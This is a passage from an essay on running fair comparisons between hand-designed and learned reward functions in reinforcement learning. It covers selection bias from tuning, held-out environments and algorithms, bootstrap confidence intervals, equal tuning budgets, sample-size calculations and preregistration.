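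In the random mazes of *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a sizeable gap between training and test performance remained even after training on 20,000 levels. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by contrast, reports that agents generalise well in simulated environments once the training data are diverse enough. The two findings are compatible, because the number of training levels needed could differ greatly between a maze and a simple control task. Larger networks also generalised better in the Procgen experiments, so these figures may not hold for newer agents.

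The policy that overfits in these experiments is a neural network with a vast number of adjustable weights. A reward function with four or eight constants has far less capacity to memorise, so these results don't show that a reward designer needs 10,000 tuning environments.

An evaluator can test a reward in a new environment by moving a trained agent there or by training a new agent there with the same reward. If a moved agent fails, the reward may be bad or the agent may have memorised its old surroundings, and training a new agent distinguishes between these explanations. But if a robot must work in unfamiliar warehouses without further training, moving the agent is the relevant test, and the agents being compared must then have the same training environments.

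Researchers often tune on a few environments and report results on a larger set. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* mentions a suggestion to tune on five of the 57 games in the Atari suite, and says little is known about how to choose such a subset. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* simulated this practice 10,000 times, choosing settings on two of six environments and scoring them on all six. Conclusions varied more between simulations with three tuning seeds than with 100, and they were noticeably more stable with three tuning environments than with two. The test was only partly held out, because the final scores included the tuning environments.

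For the test itself, it is better to spread the runs over many environments. In the earlier worked example, environment fit has a variance of 0.006 and single runs a variance of 0.04. A hundred runs in one new environment estimate performance over the range with a standard error of 0.080, nearly all of it from the choice of environment. Ten runs in each of ten environments reduce the standard error to 0.032, and one run in each of a hundred reduces it to 0.021. If environments take a lot of work to build, ten may be a sensible compromise.

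### Algorithms the reward was not tuned for

To hold out an algorithm, the researcher freezes the reward constants and trains new agents with an algorithm that nobody used during tuning. Booth and colleagues' rankings of rewards agreed very little between algorithms, although noise and a small sample account for some of the disagreement.

But the new algorithm has its own hyperparameters. Eimer and colleagues note that published settings typically don't transfer well to other environments or algorithms. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, DQN with settings from another environment looked much worse on Lunar Lander than a supposedly new algorithm, but improved greatly after retuning. If a frozen reward fails under an untuned algorithm, the researcher can't tell whether the reward or a hyperparameter such as the learning rate caused the failure.

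She therefore has to tune the new algorithm, and should do so separately for each reward, trying the same number of settings for each. A learning rate that suits a reward of 1 per step may be far too high for a reward of 100, even if the two describe the same task. If she tunes the algorithm only on the hand-designed reward and reuses the settings for the learned one, as in the Eureka comparison, she favors the hand-designed reward. The tuning also has to use different seeds and environments from the final test.

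Testing a reward with a held-out algorithm can be unfair, even when the test is done carefully. A company that always uses PPO may have written its reward to help PPO learn, so failure under another algorithm is irrelevant to it. Singh and colleagues define the best reward relative to the agent, which makes suiting a particular agent part of the reward's purpose. The test is fair for a reference reward that ships with a benchmark for everyone to use, or for a learned reward presented as a description of what people want, because both are supposed to work with many algorithms.

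Researchers have often developed the hand-designed and learned rewards with different algorithms, so testing with only one of those algorithms favors the reward developed with it. Suppose the hand-designed reward was tuned with PPO and has a success rate of 0.80 with PPO and 0.60 with a second algorithm. The learned reward was developed with the second algorithm and has a success rate of 0.70 with PPO and 0.72 with the second algorithm. Each reward outperforms the other on the algorithm used to develop it, but their averages, 0.70 and 0.71, are almost equal. Reporting results for only one algorithm could make one reward look clearly better.

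If the aim is to show that learned rewards are better, one defensible choice is to run the comparison with the algorithm that the hand-designed reward was tuned for. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* similarly recommends environments where the developers of the older method have already worked hard to make it succeed. A win for the new method there is more convincing, although a loss would be hard to interpret.

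Algorithms are also much harder to sample than environments. Only a handful are in common use, and no one has a way to generate new ones at random. A thousand runs under one held-out algorithm give a precise result for that algorithm, but they are still a sample of only one algorithm.

### Intervals from a few runs

Held-out tests often consist of very few runs. For n runs with mean score x̄ and standard deviation s, the usual 95% interval is

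x̄ ± t × s/√n

where t depends on n and is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. With the worked example's standard deviation of 0.20, that comes to ±0.50 for three runs, ±0.25 for five and ±0.14 for ten. A difference of 0.1 between two rewards tested on five seeds each therefore means very little.

The formula also assumes roughly normal scores. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes a case where this assumption is badly wrong: when DQN trains on Puddle World, about 5% of runs fail catastrophically. Ten runs include no such failure about 60% of the time, and the researcher then overestimates the average and believes the estimate is precise. In this case, about 20 runs were enough for reliable bootstrap intervals and 30 for a good estimate of the average. The paper's general advice is that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims, and that even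 30 can be too few.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five published algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games. They then drew small samples from these runs to imitate the few runs in an ordinary paper. Median scores from these samples varied so much that they could rank two algorithms in the wrong order. Reliable medians required 50 to 100 runs, more than is feasible for most projects.

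They recommend a *stratified bootstrap*, which combines the runs from all the tasks:

1. For each task, draw n scores at random from the n measured there, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the overall result from the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two rewards, the researcher bootstraps the difference between their scores. This needs few assumptions, but it can't make up for too few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals were too narrow with three runs per task. With three scores on a single task, 1 in 27 resamples (3.7%) consists entirely of the lowest score. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it runs from the lowest score to the highest. All three runs fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, and the interval then misses it.

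The stratified version also treats the tasks as fixed. With ten runs in each of ten environments, the worked example would give an interval of about ±0.04 for performance in those ten environments. The interval should be about ±0.06 for the whole range of environments they came from, and to get it the researcher has to resample the environments as well as the runs.

Agarwal and colleagues prefer to summarise scores by the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom quarters of all runs and averages the rest. It needs fewer runs than the median to give a stable estimate, and a few games with extreme scores don't dominate it. On a single task, however, it can hide the runs that matter most. Suppose agents trained on one reward succeed 90% of the time, except for one agent in five that never succeeds, while agents trained on another reward always succeed 80% of the time. The first reward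 has the lower mean (0.72 against 0.80) but the higher interquartile mean (0.90 against 0.80). *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* makes the same objection and finds the measure most useful across collections of environments.

More recent advice has mostly confirmed these recommendations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length guide, calls a result from one seed an anecdote and recommends bootstrap intervals. It adds a correction for making many comparisons. If two equally good rewards are compared on 20 independent tasks, there is a 64% chance that at least one 95% interval shows a difference. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of comparisons, which here means using 99.75% intervals. Agarwal and colleagues would rather replace yes-or-no significance tests with estimates of how large the difference might be.

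### Best runs and best settings

Some papers report the best score instead of the average. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of CURL, an algorithm whose published results used maxima and appeared to beat those of a rival, DER. When they scored DER the same way, it came out far ahead of CURL, and their 100 runs of each algorithm strongly suggested that DER was better. In the worked example, the best of five runs would be about 0.23 above the average, so comparing one reward's best run with another's average could show a large difference even if the two rewards were identical.

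*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* advises against reporting performance with the best hyperparameters for an environment, because there are too many ways to go wrong. Researchers who do so anyway should test the same number of settings for each method. A method with one hyperparameter might get six values, and a method with two might get three values of one combined with two of the other. Even if researchers retest the chosen setting on fresh seeds, the narrow interval around its new score doesn't include the uncertainty about whether it was the right choice.

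The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole tuning process many times and report how the result varies. Since that takes a lot of computation, the paper suggests approximating it with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the runs of every setting and records the highest average. This shows how unstable the choice of setting is. However, if the recorded figure is the winning average itself, resampling adds to the selection bias instead of removing it, because every resample gives the settings another chance to score well by luck. In the worked example, with 20 equally good settings and ten runs each, the ordinary winner's average would be about 0.12 too high, and the average of the resampled winners about 0.16 too high.

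The researcher could fix this by scoring each resample's winning setting on the runs left out of that resample, on average three or four of the original ten. Those runs played no part in choosing the setting, so their average is unbiased. The same method works for reward constants when a program drew all the candidates in advance. Like the budget formula of Dodge and colleagues, it doesn't suit hand tuning, where each new reward depends on earlier results.

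## How to run a fair comparison

Each method in the last two sections removes one part of the bias. To compare a hand-designed reward with a learned one, a researcher has to combine these methods in the right order, because a test can't become secret again after someone has seen its results. In the worked example of twenty candidates, the designer's reported lead was 0.25, of which 0.11 came from lucky seeds, 0.08 from environment fit and 0.06 from real quality. The table shows which steps address each part.

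| Step | What it removes |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the task metric before anyone starts tuning | The advantage of a side that supplied the measure or picked it afterwards |
| 2. Declare the design procedure on each side, with several designers and several runs of the learning method | The risk of mistaking one lucky designer or one lucky fit for a good method |
| 3. Give both sides the same tuning budget and log every attempt | The gain from extra attempts, including the 0.06 of real quality |
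| 4. Divide environments and seeds into a tuning set and a sealed test set | Nothing by itself, but steps 5 and 6 depend on it |
| 5. Freeze both rewards and train new agents on fresh seeds | Lucky seeds (0.11) |
| 6. Test once in the sealed environments, and with new algorithms if the claim covers them | Fit to the tuning environment (0.08) or algorithm |
| 7. Analyse paired differences and report several budgets | No bias, but some of the noise and the reliance on one arbitrary budget |

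Most of these rules are already in use outside reinforcement learning. AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, compares algorithms for training neural networks by how fast they reach a target score on tasks such as translation and speech recognition.

### A metric that belongs to neither side

Booth and colleagues advise defining the reward twice. The first step is to use the version that defines the problem as the task metric. A benchmark's reference reward can't be the metric if it is also one of the rewards being compared.

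The written definition should include details that look minor, such as the success threshold, the length of training, and whether the score measures learning speed or the finished policy. Someone who can set the threshold or the training length after seeing the results can sometimes choose the winner. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen AlgoPerf entries, and relaxing every target by 12% moved one entry from sixth place to first. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* reports that shorter experiments dramatically change the ranking of algorithms on Atari games.

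Both sides also need the same access to the metric during tuning. If the designer sees the success rate after every run, the developers of the learned reward should be allowed to use it to choose their settings. If the learned reward is meant to work without a metric, the designer should have to work from videos as well.

A comparison benefits from a third group of agents trained on the task metric itself. Lee and colleagues trained such a group on each benchmark's success signal, with the same computing budget as their own search. If these agents do as well as the others, neither side's reward design has helped much.

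### What counts as an attempt

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first AlgoPerf competition handled tuning. In one division, entrants declared in advance which hyperparameter values to search. For each task, the organisers tried five configurations from that range and kept the fastest. They did this five times with different seeds and used the median as the entry's result. In the other division, any time a program spent tuning itself counted as training time.

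Both sides should know the budget before they start. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced AlgoPerf, reports that a successful entry needs a search range suited to the number of trials. People designing rewards by hand probably also need to suit their search to the number of attempts. A designer with five attempts would do well to start from a familiar reward, while one with a hundred has room to try unfamiliar ones.

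The declaration for the hand-designed side describes the designers' experience, their instructions and tools, what they see after each run, and how long they have, because a person can't just declare a range of numbers and leave the rest to the organisers. Ideally, the designers don't belong to the team that invented the learned method. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* uses the term "designer's curse" for the usual situation, in which researchers have spent months improving their own algorithm and know far less about how to tune its rival. If outside designers are unavailable, the paper suggests handicapping one's own method, such as by giving it fewer attempts. A win under that handicap is more convincing, although a loss is little evidence either way.

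A reward counts as an attempt if someone trained an agent on it and looked at the result. A new fit to the same preference data also counts. A changed prompt belongs in the log too, with the number of runs that followed it. *ROOT* counts even failed attempts towards its budget, which is sensible because an error message can also inform the search.

Learning rates and other hyperparameters are harder to deal with. Booth and colleagues suspect that tuning them together with the reward works better than fixing the reward first. One solution is to let each side use its runs to tune whatever it likes. Another is to use the same settings for every reward, as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did, but those settings should not have been chosen for one of the rewards.

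Dictating how a side arranges its attempts seems less necessary. The BIRD researchers gave Eureka 80 candidates per search and compared two schedules, in which the rounds grew or shrank, with constant rounds of 8, 16 or 80 candidates. Averaged over ten tasks, success rates differed by at most 0.03. The differences reached 0.10 on the three tasks with the most room for improvement, so the arrangement still belongs in the declaration.

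### Runs, hours, labels or money

Equal budgets require a common unit, and the choice of unit can affect the result. AlgoPerf measures time. In the 2026 results, Schedule-Free AdamW came first when written with the software library PyTorch, but the equivalent version in another library, JAX, finished outside the top three. Kasimbeg and colleagues attribute this to differences in running speed. When they counted training steps instead of time, methods with slow but effective steps scored slightly better. This probably understates the effect of changing the unit, because entries that had run out of time still counted as failures.

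The methods compared in reward design use different resources. A hand designer mostly uses training runs and her own time. A reward learned from preferences also needs labels, and a machine-written reward needs calls to a language model. On two tasks, *ROOT* used less training compute than Eureka but made more model requests, so which was cheaper depends on prices. *ROOT* includes a warning that the number of requests doesn't measure monetary cost. In the BIRD experiments, about 1,500 searches used about 2.2 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), or roughly 1.5 million per search.

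The training run is the most natural unit for setting equal budgets to remove selection bias, because every run produces another score to choose by. Runs shouldn't be the only limit, however, because a designer who thinks for three hours between runs is using a different procedure from one who thinks for ten minutes, and five hundred preference labels contain information that no run provides. A reasonable rule is to give both sides the same number of training runs, cap the human hours on each side, and report the actual labels, model calls and computing time, so that readers can calculate the cost at their own prices.

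The hours that engineers spend building the learning method are easy to leave out. They are spent only once, so they matter much less if the method will design a thousand rewards than if it will design one. The years that designers spent learning their trade are also one-off time. Reporting one-off hours separately from hours per task avoids having to decide how to divide them among tasks.

### Sealed environments and frozen rewards

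Before tuning starts, someone outside both teams should set aside test environments and a range of test seeds. If the environments come from a generator, that person can draw them after both rewards are final. If there are too few environments to set any aside, nested cross-validation is an alternative, though it needs new designers for every round.

AlgoPerf's held-out tests show how much a small change to a task can affect results. The organisers modified some of the tasks, for example by changing a component of the neural network, and an entry that trained too slowly on the modified task lost its score on the original. On a chemistry task, five of eleven entries (counting the baseline) lost a valid score this way because they took more than four times as long as the fastest entry on the modified version.

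When the budget runs out, each side submits one reward and its training settings. If the reward is learned, that side submits the trained network, which must not keep learning during the test. The tester then trains agents from scratch on both rewards, for the same number of steps and with seeds that nobody has used. If the claim is that a reward works with many learning algorithms, the tester also uses an algorithm that neither side tuned with, and tunes its hyperparameters separately for each reward.

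Each team runs the test once. If a team revises its reward after seeing the results and wants to test again, it needs new sealed environments, because the old ones have become tuning data.

### How large the test has to be

The researcher should test both rewards in the same environments and analyse the difference between their scores in each one. An easy environment raises both scores, so its effect cancels out in the difference. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends this kind of paired test because it can detect a difference that two separate confidence intervals would miss.

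Let d be the smallest difference worth detecting and s the standard deviation of the paired differences between environments. The number of environments needed is about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

Suppose each side tries 20 candidates with five seeds each, for 100 tuning runs a side. In the earlier worked example, 20 attempts gave a true advantage of 0.056 over a single attempt, so that is a reasonable difference to look for. If s is 0.15, the formula gives 57 environments, and a t-test requires about two more. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many environments.

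In the worked example, s is about 0.15 when the tester trains eight agents per reward in each environment. That takes 57 × 2 × 8 = 912 test runs, more than four times the 200 runs that the two sides used for tuning. The tester can reduce the number of test runs by using more environments and training fewer agents in each.

| Agents per reward in each environment | s | Environments needed | Test runs in total |
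|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 231 | 462 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 131 | 524 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 81 | 648 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 56 | 896 |

(The last row has 56 environments instead of 57 because s is slightly below 0.15 before rounding.) If a program generates the environments, training one agent per reward in each environment takes the least compute. If somebody has to build every environment by hand, the last row may be better.

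Pairing greatly reduces the number of environments needed. Suppose the environments also vary in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Without pairing, each side would run in its own random set of environments, and the researcher would need about 257 environments per side with eight agents in each.

A researcher can report results for several budgets by saving the reward that each side would have submitted after, say, one, five and twenty attempts, and testing all of them at the end. The BIRD researchers did something similar with tuning scores, treating the first 16 candidates of a longer search as a search with a budget of 16. They point out that this is valid only if the total budget doesn't affect how the search begins. It may well affect how a human designer begins, since someone who knows she has twenty attempts can take more risks with the first five.

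### Why one designer isn't enough

Comparing two finished rewards across 57 environments can show which reward is better, but not which design procedure is better, because the comparison includes only one reward from each procedure.

In the worked example, the true quality of a designer's final reward after twenty attempts has a standard deviation of about 0.058, even if all designers are equally skilled. If a study compares one designer's reward with the reward from one run of an equally good learning method, the two will differ in true quality by more than 0.056 about half the time. A large enough test will detect this real difference, and the researcher may then wrongly conclude that one method is better.

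A fair comparison of the procedures needs several designers and an equal number of independent runs of the learning method. Suppose each resulting reward is used to train one agent in each of 57 environments. Detecting an average difference of 0.056 between the procedures then takes about 21 designers, or about 28 if the designers also differ in skill with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 28 designers, the study would need 5,600 tuning runs and about 3,200 test runs. Training eight agents instead of one in each environment would only reduce the number of designers to about 25, since most of the remaining variation is between designers.

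These figures depend on invented variances and assume that no environment systematically suits one side. A pilot study with a few designers would give better figures. Finding 28 people is possible for a small task, since Booth and colleagues recruited 30 for one-hour sessions, but probably unrealistic for a humanoid robot. A researcher with one expert designer can still publish a useful comparison of two rewards, as long as she doesn't describe it as a comparison of people with algorithms.

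### Tasks that nobody can score

Booth and colleagues admit that specifying a task metric is often hard. For example, no simple formula measures whether a robot dog trots naturally. People who took no part in the tuning can judge videos instead, as long as they don't know which reward produced which video.

*ROOT* gives a usable template, in which raters read a description of the requested behaviour and watch two videos labelled A and B, in random order and without method names. They choose the better match or say there is no clear difference. The published preference leaves out ties, which can make a small advantage look larger. If 40% of judgements are ties and 60% of the rest favour one reward, only 36% of all judgements favour it, against 24% for the other. Reporting the ties as well avoids this problem.

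The BIRD researchers measured how consistent such ratings are. When a rater unknowingly saw a clip again, they gave it the same task completion score, on a five-point scale, 84% of the time. Two different raters gave the same score only 42% of the time, though they mostly put the clips in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.83). For naturalness the correlation was 0.54. Each rater should judge both sides of a comparison, or a strict rater could decide the result. The two raters knew what the study was about, so outsiders would be a safer choice.

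Video can also hide information that raters need. Some of the BIRD clips had camera angles that obscured the outcome, and the researchers had to render them again. *ROOT* gives the simulator's record of whether the robot fell to the video models that make its final ratings. Human raters could also get this record, or a measurement of how hard the robot pressed on a patient's arm.

The plan should specify the question raters will answer and require test episodes to be chosen at random, so that nobody can pick a reward's best moments. Detecting a 60% preference with 80% power takes about 194 independent judgements, not counting ties. Ten people who watch the same pair of videos don't provide ten independent judgements of the rewards, because an agent's lucky episode would influence all ten.

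### An old reward with no tuning log

Many comparisons use a hand-designed reward that was released with a benchmark years ago. Lee and colleagues describe the dense rewards in their comparison as expert engineering and a strong baseline. That is fair, but we can't tell from this description how much the rewards were tuned.

One remedy is to retune the old reward under the protocol. A designer starts from the reward's shipped constants and gets the same number of runs, algorithm and tuning environments as the learned reward. The old reward still benefits from an unknown number of earlier attempts, so a win for the learned reward would be more convincing than usual, while a loss might only reflect those attempts. The comparison should include both the original and retuned rewards, since retuning can make a reward worse.

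The easier remedy is to leave the shipped reward as it is and make a narrower claim, for example that the learned reward trains better agents than the shipped one with this algorithm and in these environments. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* takes a similar view of software with default hyperparameters. Comparing two packages with their defaults is reasonable, but the result applies to the packages, not to the algorithms inside them. The narrower claim is enough for someone deciding whether to replace the shipped reward. Claiming that machine-written rewards surpass human ones requires at least a comparison with a retuned version of the shipped reward.

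### Keeping the record

*Preregistration* means writing down the hypothesis, procedure and analysis before collecting the data, and storing a dated copy where others can check it. Medical researchers do this for clinical trials. For a comparison of rewards, the plan would state the metric, the budgets, the intended range of environments, the number of designers, and the difference the test can detect. The researchers would record the two frozen rewards in a second dated entry before anyone opens the sealed environments.

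The researchers can still depart from the plan if a simulator turns out to have a bug, but they have to say so. Preregistration can't stop someone from running the comparison privately and registering the plan afterward, which is another reason to let an outsider keep the test environments.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) provides a good starting point for the tuning log. A Reward Report is a six-section document that designers keep updating while a system is in use. It covers how they scaled the terms of the reward against one another, which metrics they used for tuning but left out of the reward, and whether they tried other algorithms. It ends with a changelog that records each update and the reason for it.

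Gilbert and colleagues wrote their template with deployed systems in mind, such as Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, and were mainly concerned with effects on users and society. The template has no entry for the number of rejected rewards. A log for a fair comparison would also have a line for every attempt, with the reward constants, the seeds and environments, the score, and what the designer changed next and why. In Hungry Thirsty, one line might record that the agent stayed at the water, so the designer lowered b from 0.8 to −0.1. A program can fill in everything except the reason. Anyone can also use the log to recount the attempts in another unit, which settles later arguments about the budget.

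### Objections

A fair comparison can be expensive. Scoring one entry in AlgoPerf's tuned division took about 3,469 hours on average on a machine with eight GPUs, and the whole competition took about 49,240 hours. Few university groups could pay for that. But reward comparisons are often much cheaper. In BIRD's Meta-World searches, each training run took about eight minutes on eight processor cores. At that rate, the 912 test runs in the example would take five days on one such machine. The full protocol may be out of reach for a large humanoid task, in which case the test has to be smaller and the published claim narrower. An unreliable comparison can also waste months of other groups' work if they build on it.

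A company whose reward only has to work in one fixed environment can skip the held-out environments, but it still needs fresh seeds. With the worked example's noise, detecting a difference of 0.056 in a single environment takes about 200 runs per reward. The company should also be fairly sure that the environment will stay fixed, because a change such as new shelves in a warehouse would mean the reward has to work in more than one environment.

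Experts bring knowledge that no budget can equalise, and I find this objection the hardest to dismiss. Someone who has designed fifty walking rewards starts with what she learned from thousands of earlier runs. Language models have the same kind of advantage, and BIRD acknowledges that information about these public benchmarks may have appeared in the training data. Unlogged knowledge can't be subtracted from either side's results, but it is part of what makes a design procedure good, and a lab that employs such an expert will benefit from it. The protocol therefore includes a description of each side's prior knowledge and equalises only the work done after the comparison starts. Choosing a new task, for which no published reward exists, limits the most direct form of this advantage. Including both experienced and inexperienced designers would show how much experience helps.

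### A version for small laboratories

A small group can get most of the protection against this bias with much less work. The group writes a one-page plan stating the metric and the tuning budget, and emails it to a colleague who isn't involved. Each side gets ten attempts at its reward, runs each attempt with three seeds, and logs them all. The colleague keeps ten environments hidden from both sides. Once both rewards are final, the colleague trains four new agents per reward in each hidden environment.

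That comes to 60 tuning runs and 80 test runs, which would take less than a day of computing at the Meta-World rate. With the worked example's variances, this test can reliably detect only differences of about 0.18 or more. It would miss the modest improvements that many papers report, but it would often show when a lead comes mostly from luck and environment fit.

The group doesn't compare design procedures, test held-out algorithms or measure results over several budgets, so its conclusion should cover only the two rewards and the algorithm it used. If even the hidden environments are too much work, retraining with both final rewards on fresh seeds and publishing the number of attempts on each side would still improve on most of the comparisons described earlier.
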